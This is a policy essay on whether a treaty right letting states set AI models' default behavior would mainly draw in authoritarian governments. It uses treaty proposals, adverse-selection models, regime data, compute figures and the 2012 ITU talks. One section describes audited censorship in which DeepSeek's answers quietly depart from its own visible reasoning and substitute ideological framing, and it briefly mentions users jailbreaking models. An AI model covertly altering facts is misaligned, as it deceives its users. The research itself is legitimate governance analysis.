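# Do rights to set AI behavior mainly attract authoritarian governments to AI treaties?

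## What would a state be offered, and what would it give up?

Researchers have proposed several international agreements to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In some of these proposals, states receive benefits in exchange for stopping building such models or promising never to start. A behavior-setting right would be one such benefit. It would let a state decide, under a binding treaty, how AI models behave by default for users in its territory, including models built in other countries.

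No treaty gives states a right to set AI behavior. Critics suspect that such a right would appeal mainly to governments that want censorship, that it would make repression look lawful, and that democracies would see little value in it. A power to decide what a chatbot tells people about politics is useful to a censor, but the same power also covers dialects and school curricula. Whether the suspicions are correct therefore depends largely on how much the right covers and what a state gives up for it.

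### What a state would give up

The usual proposal is a cap on the computing power used to train a model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) treats such a cap as the basic form of an agreement and assumes that the NATO members and China sign it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps chips perform in training) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a signatory could not train another model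 like it. Signatories would also restrict some research on AI algorithms and keep any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, in monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would reach well beyond the large AI companies.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note on artificial general intelligence (AGI), sets the threshold a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP. Below that threshold, a state could still train a fairly large national model and decide how it behaves. Under the stricter draft, the state would have to rely on small models, existing models, or whatever its treaty partners supply, which makes a promised say over foreign models worth more to it.

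Most governments would give up little at first, because they have no frontier AI program to close. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) counted mainly the United States and China as frontier AI states in January 2025, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. Nearly every other state would give up the option to build a frontier program later, but that option has value, and governments dislike signing options away. Finke expects signatories to want a plausible way to leave, since their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and argues that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty.

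### What it would get in return

An inducement is a benefit that a state receives for joining an agreement and accepting its limits. In a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dennis and colleagues sort the AI benefits that countries could share into three types. The first is resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data and technical training. The second is access to finished systems through apps, programming interfaces (APIs) or open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and alter them. The third is money, such as a share of AI companies' profits.

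States could make any of these conditional on compliance with safety rules. Dennis and colleagues also acknowledge that sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI anyway, and that a powerful state could use the benefits as leverage over the countries that receive them. Clare, Manning and Dennis point out in a shorter piece with the same title that people in more than 150 countries have already downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times.

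Events in 2026 made guaranteed access look more valuable. On June 12 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the AI company Anthropic to suspend every foreign national's access to its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI. Anthropic ultimately cut off all its customers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that legal commentators regarded this as the first enforcement of export controls against the use of a running model, rather than against chips or model weights, and that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be shut off overnight. A treaty that guaranteed supply would offer something that an ordinary contract with a US company does not.

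States may also want assurances about their safety. Scher and colleagues mention security as an inducement, along with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and they keep economic sanctions in reserve. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of their options is to write respect for sovereignty into US model specifications, the documents in which developers state how their models should behave. That would reassure other states through common rules, without giving any of them control over models at home.

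Patell and Guest also warn that if AI makes the United States far stronger relative to everyone else, the country may have more to gain from breaking a promise it makes now than it would lose in reputation. The same problem applies to a promised right to set AI behavior.

Forethought's plan comes closest to giving states a voice over model behavior. It proposes a joint AGI project modeled on Intelsat, the international satellite organization. The founders would be the United States, its four Five Eyes intelligence partners and a few countries essential to chip production, and members would ban frontier training outside the project. Votes would be allocated by equity, with the United States holding 52 percent and the other founders sharing 15 percent. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include setting the alignment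 targets, which Forethought defines as the fundamental parts of the model specification.

Countries outside the project that stop frontier training count as "in good standing". They get cheap but restricted API access, the ability to trade in AI-related products, commitments that the project will not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share in 10 percent of the equity, half of it split equally between countries and half by population. They get no right to set how the models behave for their own users. The draft treaty also calls for constraints that keep the AI from being loyal to any single country, which is hard to reconcile with a government wanting a model to take its side. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, so it may have left out the right to set model behavior without deliberately rejecting it.

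The GovAI paper does not offer states a right to set AI behavior either. The closest it comes is describing a motive for one, which Dennis and colleagues call technological self-determination. Most countries may come to rely on foreign AI while having little influence over its development, so they propose helping these countries get the resources to shape AI themselves. A treaty to limit frontier AI rules out much of that help, and a say over AI behavior could partly substitute for it.

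### How the right differs from a vote or a law

A shared model specification would apply to everyone. Suppose a small country wants models to describe a border dispute in a certain way. Under Forethought's rules, it would need two-thirds of the votes, and the United States could block the change alone, since everyone else together holds at most 48 percent. If the country won, users all over the world would get its description of the border. A behavior-setting right would let it choose the description for its own users without anyone's agreement, and nothing would change for users abroad.

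Governments can already pass laws about what AI models do. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models in use, a domestic regulator has direct authority over companies and users inside its territory but binds a foreign provider only if that provider sells or operates there. A provider that dislikes the rules can stay out of that market. To add much to these existing powers, a treaty right would have to require the developer's home state to ensure that the developer keeps serving the country and adapts the model as the country asks.

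Governments tend to discuss these matters as AI sovereignty, a state's ability to make its own choices about the AI that people use in its territory. *Sovereign AI* (2025) divides it into data, computing infrastructure, control over models, and "normative alignment", which covers local languages, values and cultural priorities. A right to set AI behavior would give a state some normative alignment after it had given up much of its control over models. This would respond to a concern raised in *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), which lists embedding values in foundation models among the ways frontier AI states could exploit the countries that depend on them. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' preferences with voting in the UN General Assembly and found that even a model from a domestic supplier did not necessarily reproduce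 its own government's positions.

The words "by default" in the definition leave open whether users can change what the state has chosen. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which covers the models behind ChatGPT, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules always hold. System rules, which only OpenAI can supply, come next, followed by the instructions of developers who build products on the model, then those of users. Guidelines come last, and a model may drop them when the context suggests it. Users could override a state's choices simply by asking if those choices entered as guidelines, but not if they entered as system rules. Guidelines would be enough for a ministry that wants models to follow the national curriculum, but a censor would need system rules, so a treaty would have to specify which of the two it grants.

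### Four degrees of local control

Localization means adapting a model to one country's language, law, institutions or norms. It can be divided into four degrees, ranging from harmless to alarming.

The mildest right would let a state set the language and tone that AI models use. A state might want models to answer in the local dialect, use the polite form of address with strangers, or speak to schoolchildren the way its teachers do.

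Compliance with local law goes further. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a country bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, and a user there who asks about gay rights is told that the request violates the country's law. The user learns that a rule exists and can look elsewhere for an answer.

A model can also omit topics without explanation. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3 on 10,030 prompts that tend to trigger censorship in DeepSeek-R1, a later model from the same Chinese company. V3 refused outright to answer only 48 of them, most of them about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

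At the far end, a model answers the question but changes the facts or the political line, which is harder to spot than a refusal. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an audit of DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics. Only 12 produced an error or an empty reply, and nearly all the others got some answer, so the model looked open. But on sensitive prompts, its final answers often departed from its own visible reasoning. The auditors concluded that DeepSeek replaces critical or objective language with ideologically aligned framing.

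A law can ban a topic or prescribe what people must say about it, so a treaty clause that allowed only "compliance with local law" could still permit every degree on this list, depending on who writes the laws.

### How developers make local changes

A developer has three main tools. The first is further training. Developers begin by training a model on a vast body of text (pretraining), then shape its responses by training it on selected examples and human ratings of its answers (post-training). To make a local version, they can repeat the second stage with local material. Albergotti, reporting on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE, says OpenAI relies on post-training for this because retraining its models from scratch would be prohibitively expensive.

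Standing instructions take fewer resources. The provider places a system message before the conversation, usually hidden from the user, and the model gives it more authority than anything the user types. Output filters are separate programs that check the model's text and block or replace it before it reaches the user.

How a right to set AI behavior would work in practice depends partly on the tool used. A provider can apply a system message or a filter only to users in one country, and an inspector could in principle read either. A change in the trained parameters stays in the model wherever it is used and is much harder to inspect. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's political restrictions come partly from training under state-mandated constraints and partly from how a company deploys it. A user who downloads the open-weight model avoids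 external filters but not the restrictions trained into the parameters. Some researchers have reversed these by training R1 further on factual answers to questions it used to suppress, and others by editing out the parameters most associated with censorship, in both cases with little loss of ability.

No tool gives a government complete control. Albergotti notes that models are somewhat unpredictable, that users can "jailbreak" them into ignoring restrictions, and that people under strict censorship may run open models on their own machines instead.

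### What one provider allows

OpenAI has published the terms on which it will localize its models, which provides an example of the limits one company sets. In its policy statement *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 6, 2026), OpenAI reports that governments "consistently" want AI systems they can build together with the company, not just translations. The statement mentions a pilot for students in Estonia.

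In ChatGPT, localization may change language and tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". Where the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT is to tell the user in each response what type of information was removed and why, without revealing the content. OpenAI promises to mark added information in the same way. In every deployment, including work for governments, OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation, or to erode participation in civic processes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the company will never use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity.

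OpenAI accepts changes to language and tone, complies with the law, and tolerates omissions if the law demands them and the user is told, but it refuses to alter the facts. This position has gaps. The Model Spec bans localization that overrides higher-level principles, but it exempts legal compliance from that ban. The rules on disclosure and objectivity cover OpenAI's own consumer products. OpenAI encourages developers who use its API to follow them but does not require it, subject to its usage policies. A ministry that built its own chatbot on the API would therefore have more room than it would inside ChatGPT. The policy also leaves open what happens when a government forbids the notice along with the content.

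More basically, these are OpenAI's own rules. It can revise them, and it concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Through its program for governments, OpenAI already offers customized versions of ChatGPT for a country's citizens without a treaty, but it decides what to provide and for how long. A right to set AI behavior would entitle a state to that customization and, depending on its wording, might extend to things that OpenAI now refuses.

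### Democracies and autocracies

Evaluating the claim that such a right attracts authoritarian governments requires a way to identify them. Political scientists classify countries by regime type, on a scale from full democracy to authoritarian rule, and the results vary with the index. One of the most widely used indices comes from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which relies on the judgments of thousands of country experts. It has four classes. Liberal democracies have free and fair elections, effective checks on the executive and the rule of law. Electoral democracies have free and fair elections but weaker safeguards. Electoral autocracies hold elections that are not free and fair, and closed autocracies do not let voters choose their rulers in multiparty elections.

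*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies (31 liberal and 56 electoral) and 92 autocracies (57 electoral and 35 closed) at the end of 2025. Some countries are so close to the dividing line that the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Autocracies have 74 percent of the world's people, largely because they include India and China. The United States dropped from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025.

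If an offer attracted every government equally, slightly more than half of the members would be autocracies. Whether a country is classed as a democracy or an autocracy is also only a rough guide to what its government would do with control over AI models. Nord and colleagues list 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic, and the governments of 32 of them censor the media. The 44 include Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, which are all still classed as democracies.

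## What would it mean for the offer to attract the wrong states?

Critics who expect a behavior-setting right to appeal mainly to authoritarian governments are worried about adverse selection, the economists' term for when an offer draws mostly the parties that the side making it least wants. For example, a health insurer that charges everyone the same price gets the most interest from people who expect to be ill, and those customers cost it the most.

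### Used cars and insurance

The best-known account of adverse selection, the economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), describes a used-car market in which owners know whether their car is bad (a "lemon") but buyers cannot tell. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them, so the cars on sale are worse than the average car on the road. Buyers come to expect this and offer less, and more of the better cars leave the market.

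Akerlof's numerical example shows that this can stop trade entirely. Car quality, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values the same car at 1.5x, so every car should be sold. But at a price p, only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell, and the average quality of those cars is p/2. Buyers will pay at most 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than p. This is true at any price, so nobody sells a car.

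Insurance textbooks already used the term "adverse selection" when Akerlof wrote. As premiums rise, healthy people drop out, which leaves a sicker group of customers and pushes premiums up again. Akerlof used this to explain why older Americans found it so hard to buy medical insurance. In a 1956 survey, 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31 percent of those over 65 did. He quotes a textbook warning about adverse selection wherever customers are free to buy or not, to choose how much cover they want, and to drop it later. Governments can similarly stay out of a treaty, opt out of some obligations if the text allows it, and usually withdraw.

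In a later essay, *Writing the "The Market for 'Lemons'"* (2003), Akerlof traces the problem to horse traders, who have always had to wonder about a horse whose owner is keen to sell it. The sponsors of an AI treaty might likewise wonder about a government that is keen to sign because of one clause.

Eagerness is not always a bad sign, though. In *Selection in Insurance Markets*, Einav and Finkelstein (2011) report that researchers have found adverse selection in some insurance markets but not in others, and that some markets show the reverse, called advantageous selection. Cautious people, for example, are more likely to buy long-term care insurance and less likely to end up in a nursing home, so the keenest customers cost insurers less. Whether a treaty offer attracts the right states or the wrong ones is likewise an empirical question.

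Einav and Finkelstein also distinguish adverse selection from moral hazard, where people behave differently once they have insurance. Both problems could arise with a right to set AI behavior. A government might sign because it wants to censor AI models, which would be selection. Another might sign for the computing power and start censoring models later because the treaty lets it, which would be moral hazard. If signatories censored AI more than other countries, that alone would not show which had happened. The remedy depends on the cause, because turning away known censors would not stop a government that starts censoring only after it joins.

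### What treaties select for

Some states are more likely than others to join a treaty, even when it offers no special inducement. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that states mostly comply with the treaties they sign. But they doubted that this shows treaties are effective, because governments may choose treaties that require little beyond what they would have done anyway.

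Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested this on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Countries that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, so they must, for instance, let residents obtain the foreign currency they need to pay suppliers abroad. The data cover up to 133 member countries between 1967 and 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 percent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 percent, which makes the promise look very effective.

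But most of the change came before states signed. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions dropped from 70 percent to 31 percent. In those last four years, they behaved much like countries that had already signed. Once von Stein corrected for the reasons why states sign, including those that can't be measured directly, the legal promise seemed to have little effect of its own. Article VIII may be an unusually strong case of selection, because the IMF usually urges countries to accept it only after they have cut their restrictions.

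The same logic suggests that countries with no frontier AI program to close would be the first to sign an AI treaty. They would keep their word, but very little would change. They would be a poor selection of signatories for a treaty meant to restrain AI development, regardless of how democratic they are, because inducements are meant to attract states that would have to give up a lot to keep the promise.

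### A model with ten states

A simple model shows how a right to set AI behavior could change the membership. A state joins if

a + v ≥ c

where a is the value of the benefits that every member gets, v is the value of the right to that state, and c is what the state loses by giving up frontier AI.

All three depend on the state's outside option, which is what it could have without joining. Avoiding penalties for staying out counts toward a, but most of any added safety from other countries' restraint does not, because a state that stays out gets it too. Similarly, v is small for a government that can already make AI companies do what it wants, even if it cares a lot about controlling them.

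Suppose there are six democracies, with costs of 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and four autocracies, with costs of 4, 5, 6 and 7. The common benefits are worth 5 to every state. The right is worth 0.5 to each democracy and 2 to each autocracy. These numbers are invented and show only how the critics could be right.

| Offer | Democracies that join | Autocracies that join | Autocracies' share of members |
|---|---|---|---|
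| Common benefits of 5, no right | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| Common benefits of 5, plus the right | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| Common benefits of 6, no right | 4 | 3 | 43% |

Without the right, the five states with costs of 5 or less join. Adding the right raises an autocracy's benefit from 5 to 7, so the two autocracies that had stayed out now join. A democracy's benefit rises only to 5.5, and the lowest cost among the remaining democracies is 6, so no more democracies join. Raising the common benefits by 1 instead would also bring in two more states, but one of them would be a democracy.

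The right changes a state's decision only if the state's cost of joining is more than a but no more than a + v. That range is 5 to 7 for autocracies and 5 to 5.5 for democracies. The number of states of each kind within these ranges matters as much as how strongly they want the right. If the right were worth 1 to democracies instead of 0.5, one more democracy would join, and autocracies would make up half of the eight members. If it were worth 2 to every state, nine would join, and four of them (44 percent) would be autocracies. The critics' result therefore holds only if autocracies value the right considerably more than democracies do and some autocracies are close to joining but not already willing.

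The model leaves out the feedback in Akerlof's car market, where bad cars drive out good ones. The two new autocracies in the table do not drive out any other members, but they might in practice if, say, voters in democracies objected to a treaty that obliged their own companies to build censored chatbots for foreign governments. If this lowered the common benefits from 5 to 4 for democracies only, the democracy with a cost of 5 would leave, and autocracies would make up four of the remaining six members (67 percent). A drop of up to 0.5 would not change who joins.

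Insurers call a repeated version of this a death spiral, and Einav and Finkelstein point to a documented case in a health plan for Harvard University employees. A treaty is less exposed to it than an insurance plan, because one member's use of the right would increase the burden on the others only through a political reaction.

### Three meanings of "mainly attracts"

The claim that the right "mainly attracts" authoritarian governments could mean that they make up most of the signatories, that they make up most of the states that join because of the right, or that they value it more than other governments do. All three are true in the table, but in other cases some could be true and others false.

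Counting signatories is the easiest test but the least informative. If every state signed a treaty, a narrow majority of its members would be authoritarian on the V-Dem index for 2025, whatever the treaty offered. Similarly, if the autocracies' costs in the ten-state model are changed to 2, 3, 4 and 5, all four join for the common benefits, together with three democracies. Autocracies still make up 57 percent of the members, as before, although no state joined because of the right.

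A better test is the share of autocracies among the states that join only because of the right. Economists use the term "additionality" for the extent to which a benefit changes behavior. In the original example, the right brings in two states, both autocracies, so the share is 100 percent, although with so few states, adding a single democracy would cut it to two-thirds. But nobody can observe which signatories would have joined anyway. Von Stein had three decades of data on an existing treaty and still needed a special statistical method to estimate something similar. For a treaty that does not exist, any answer has to be inferred from how governments have behaved in comparable situations.

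The remaining meaning concerns how much governments want the right. In the example, each autocracy values it four times as much as each democracy does. The right is worth 9.5 in total to the seven members, and autocracies receive 8 of that, or 84 percent. Much of the available evidence bears on this meaning, because censorship laws and demands on technology companies suggest which governments want control over information. But wanting the right may not change a government's decision to sign. In the version where the autocracies have low costs, they still value the right four times as much, but all of them would have signed without it.

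Concern about the treaty's membership is justified only if the additionality claim is true, meaning that the right attracts governments that would not otherwise sign. People who worry about handing a tool to censors may care more about which governments value the right, because a government that would have signed anyway can still use it.

### When would this harm the treaty?

A treaty to limit frontier AI is meant to stop certain models from being built, so an authoritarian signatory that builds none of them is complying. Attracting mainly authoritarian governments becomes a problem if they are more likely to cheat, if they could not have built frontier AI anyway, or if the right to set AI behavior harms the people they govern.

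There are some reasons to expect more cheating from autocracies. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that authoritarian governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures, which would make a secret AI project harder to discover. There are also historical examples in *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which looked for breaches of five international security arrangements. Iran belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but had a secret nuclear program, which an opposition group exposed in 2002. Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite having joined the convention against them, and defectors later revealed the program.

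These cases show that authoritarian members sometimes cheat, but not how often they cheat compared with democracies, because Wasil and colleagues looked for notable breaches rather than counting how many members complied. Democracies can also be unreliable partners. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, and inspectors found that Iran kept complying at first. The treaty's design also seems to matter a lot. The biological weapons convention had no formal inspections, while the draft AI treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would allow them at short notice.

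Judging by the model, states that are hard to persuade tend to be weakly attached once they have joined, whatever kind of government they have, which is another reason to worry about the newcomers. The autocracy with a cost of 7 gets exactly 7 from joining, so it would want to leave or cheat if frontier AI became slightly more valuable. The democracy that joins when the common benefits rise to 6 also only breaks even.

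The right could help with enforcement, because AI companies provide the service continuously and could cut it off. A government that values the right highly has a lot to lose if inspectors catch it cheating. But the threat doesn't help if the cheating stays hidden, since the government then keeps the right and any other benefits without complying. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on AI benefits as a bargaining tool, Justen raises another drawback, which applies to model access in general. If the provider can easily withdraw a benefit, the recipient needs more reason to believe that the provider will keep its promise.

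States that could not have built frontier AI pose a different problem, because the treaty would reward them for giving up an ability they did not have. Most of them should lose little by joining, so they should join for the common benefits alone. The right to set AI behavior would persuade such a state to join only if the state strongly valued keeping its options open or gained little from the common benefits. The treaty would then have granted the right in return for very little restraint.

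Having these states sign would still help. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which proposed the draft treaty, points out that members have to monitor every country outside the agreement, and that such countries could host banned research or attract AI researchers who want to continue it. But Justen warns that if governments expect generous compensation for slowing down, they may speed up their AI programs first to gain bargaining power. The US program Atoms for Peace shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries and may have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. A right to adjust a foreign model's behavior seems less likely to have a similar effect than a gift of chips or model weights, since it does not help a country train its own model, but it could still encourage governments to start a program just to have something to trade.

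The treaty could work well and still make some residents' lives worse. In the example, the right attracts two additional members, but all four autocracies can use it. Residents of the two autocracies that would have joined anyway bear any harm the right does, and the treaty gains nothing in exchange. The three democratic members could misuse the right too. The harm depends on how much the right adds to what these governments can already do. If a government can obtain a censored model without a treaty, the right changes little for its residents, but it also gives the government little reason to join.

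### The autocracy that the treaty needs most

Regime shares count every signatory equally, which may be seriously misleading for this kind of treaty. The MIRI team argues that a single reckless project outside the agreement could cancel out the restraint of everyone inside it, and considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. Finke reaches a similar conclusion by considering how members might leave. In the scenario he treats as representative, a country outside the agreement that used to be far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and begins to build. Because the fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, he recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice.

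Suppose that the autocracy with a cost of 7 is the only one of the ten states in the example that could realistically build frontier AI. With no right, the treaty has five members but fails to restrain that state. Raising the common benefits to 6 brings in two more members and gives a respectable 43 percent share of autocracies, but that state still stays out. The right brings it in, so the offer whose membership looks worst is the only one of the three that achieves the treaty's purpose.

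The sponsors could instead persuade this state by raising the common benefits from 5 to 7, and five of the nine members would then be democracies. They would have to provide the extra benefits to all nine, so offering the right could require them to give up much less, but people living under censorship would bear part of the difference.

A state with a real chance of developing frontier AI may also want far more than a say over chatbots. Justen distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, and thinks a country asked to give up an advanced AI program may demand power, such as model weights or a veto over important decisions about frontier AI. Control over what models tell its citizens could matter little to a government that hopes AI will transform its economy or armed forces. The right to set AI behavior would persuade such a government only if the rest of the offer were already almost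 enough.

Pressure is another alternative. The MIRI team expects access to technology to persuade most countries that have many advanced chips to join, because they depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. If that failed, the team would turn to trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans. Defenders of this right would therefore have to show both that a capable autocracy likes it and that money, security guarantees, access to AI and threats would not bring that country into the treaty with less harm to its residents.

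### Which states' restraint matters?

The United States and China are still the only countries at the frontier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the threshold in a Californian law, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As of July 30, 2026, published estimates put no developer based in any of the twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, at that level. The French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere came closest. The cap in MIRI's draft treaty is a hundred times lower, so it could bind companies well short of the frontier.

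Computing power is similarly concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. American companies own some of the remaining 18 percent or so. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not determine who owns it or can use it. A government that hosts an American data center may be unable to train its own model there.

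Plans are more informative about who might catch up. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security, counts 185 national projects, 59 percent of them for infrastructure such as data centers and chip clusters. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced data centers of roughly a gigawatt or more in six countries outside the United States, China and Europe. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also mention projects of that size in France and Australia. The table sorts these eight countries by whether V-Dem classifies them as democracies or autocracies for 2025.

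| Country | Class | Announced large data centers | Other signs of a route to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Autocracy | 5 GW | Companies trying to catch up, very fast construction |
| India | Autocracy | 5 GW | Attractive location for data centers |
| Saudi Arabia | Autocracy | 3.5 GW | Capital and energy |
| South Korea | Democracy | 4 GW | Many notable models, makes memory chips |
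| Canada | Democracy | 3.6 GW | Cohere |
| Brazil | Democracy | 2.5 GW | Little beyond the data centers |
| France | Democracy | Gigawatt-scale plans | Mistral |
| Australia | Democracy | Gigawatt-scale plans | Little beyond the data centers |

Three of the eight countries are autocracies, or 38 percent, close to the 40 percent in the invented example. Their share of announced capacity is higher, at 57 percent (13.5 of 23.6 gigawatts across the six countries with figures). That share depends heavily on India, which holds competitive elections but which V-Dem classifies as authoritarian. If India counted as a democracy, the authoritarian share would drop to 36 percent. Including Europe would also lower it, since Europe 2031 projects 21 gigawatts there by 2031.

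Announced data centers may never open, and data centers alone do not make a state a strong candidate. In mid-2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues knew of no major AI chip cluster operating in South Korea or Australia, and they expected the large French and Australian projects at best to match what the industry's leaders had built years earlier. South Korea nevertheless ranked third in notable AI models released in 2025, according to MLex's *South Korea ranks third in notable AI models*, a news summary of Stanford University's AI Index. Canada, France, South Korea and the UAE, the only autocracy of the four, look like the strongest candidates because they combine large building plans with companies that already develop models.

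Japan could join them. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that SoftBank, Fujitsu, NEC and other Japanese firms run or have announced their own computing clusters, although the data centers that Europe 2031 lists for Japan are smaller, in the hundreds of megawatts. The route is probably unrealistic for many other countries. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats dependence on US and Chinese technology as unavoidable and recommends responses such as specializing in one part of the supply chain or pooling sovereignty with other countries.

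Some governments matter because they can stop others from building advanced AI. Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, a company in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are all democracies. Scher and colleagues would start their treaty's governing council with just the United States and China but expect it to admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI. These democracies would have a strong claim to a seat, so a right to set AI behavior would have to appeal to them, or at least not put them off.

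The Gulf states come closest to the capable autocracy in the example. *AI oases*, by Mulani and Fort, describes the UAE and Saudi Arabia as emerging contenders in frontier AI, with advantages in capital, energy and centralized government. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an AI data center takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, compared with 24 in the United States, though they warn that war in the region could slow construction. Despite these advantages, the UAE is not yet a leader in AI more broadly. The Arab Gulf States Institute cites studies that rank it 32nd of 109 countries for AI maturity, ahead of Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

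The Gulf states also depend on foreign chips. The Middle East Institute expects the region to become a third global center of computing power, but one tied commercially and technically to American firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a treaty controlling chip exports, predicts that the UAE and Saudi Arabia could resent limits on their supply. Resentment might make them value a concession on AI behavior, but their dependence also gives the United States another powerful way to persuade them, by offering or withholding chips. China could not easily replace American chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and China would also be a signatory to the proposed treaties. At least for now, a right to set AI behavior is probably not the only thing that could persuade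 either Gulf state to join.

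## Which governments took up comparable treaty offers?

Three existing treaties offered governments something partly like a right to set AI behavior. A telecommunications treaty negotiated in Dubai in 2012 touched on the state's role in running the internet. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, gives governments claims on data held in other countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promises help with civilian nuclear energy to countries that give up nuclear weapons. None is a close match, and together they give mixed evidence on whether such offers mainly attract authoritarian governments.

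### The offer in Dubai

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, maintains a treaty on how telephone operators in different countries connect their networks and pay each other. In December 2012 its members met to revise the 1988 version, and some of them wanted to extend it to the internet. Pepper and Sharp, in an account of the conference for the network equipment company Cisco, describe proposals that would have let each country regulate its own "national segment" of the internet. A week into the talks, Algeria, Bahrain, China, Iraq, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and the United Arab Emirates announced a draft that gave states the right to manage the internet, including its names and addresses.

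Across the three treaties, this draft came closest to a behavior-setting right because it would have let each government decide how a global technology works on its own territory. It was dropped during the negotiations. The treaty in ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013) recognizes each state's "sovereign right" to regulate its telecommunications, but its articles exclude "content-related aspects" and do not mention the internet. States are to "endeavour" to keep networks secure and to limit spam ("unsolicited bulk electronic communications").

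Some of the language about the internet moved into Resolution 3, a non-binding attachment. It instructs the head of the ITU to keep the organization active in internet policy and refers to a paragraph in an earlier UN document on the roles of governments, companies and civil society. According to Pepper and Sharp, that paragraph gives a role in internet public policy to governments and intergovernmental bodies, but not to companies or civil society.

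The treaty's preamble also recognizes a "right of access of Member States to international telecommunication services". Sudan and Cuba had proposed a version of this clause in response to sanctions that cut them off from foreign services. *WCIT* (2012), published by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, mentions an argument that states could use the clause to make companies serve territories the companies would rather avoid. A right to set AI behavior would need a similar guarantee of access.

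Iran forced a vote on the clause, which passed by 77 to 33 with 8 abstentions. The United States, the United Kingdom, Sweden and others then announced that they would not sign the treaty.

People who followed the talks disagreed about how much power was at stake. Access Now, a digital rights group, objected that governments often use "security" as an excuse for censorship and that the security article did nothing to limit them. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, called such fears "ITU-phobia". It pointed out that governments could already monitor and filter traffic, that the ITU cannot enforce anything, and that the United States had kept nearly everything it disliked out of the text. It blamed the split on Resolution 3 and the use of votes instead of consensus. Pepper and Sharp attributed it more to the right of access, which came so late that delegations had no time to consult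 their capitals.

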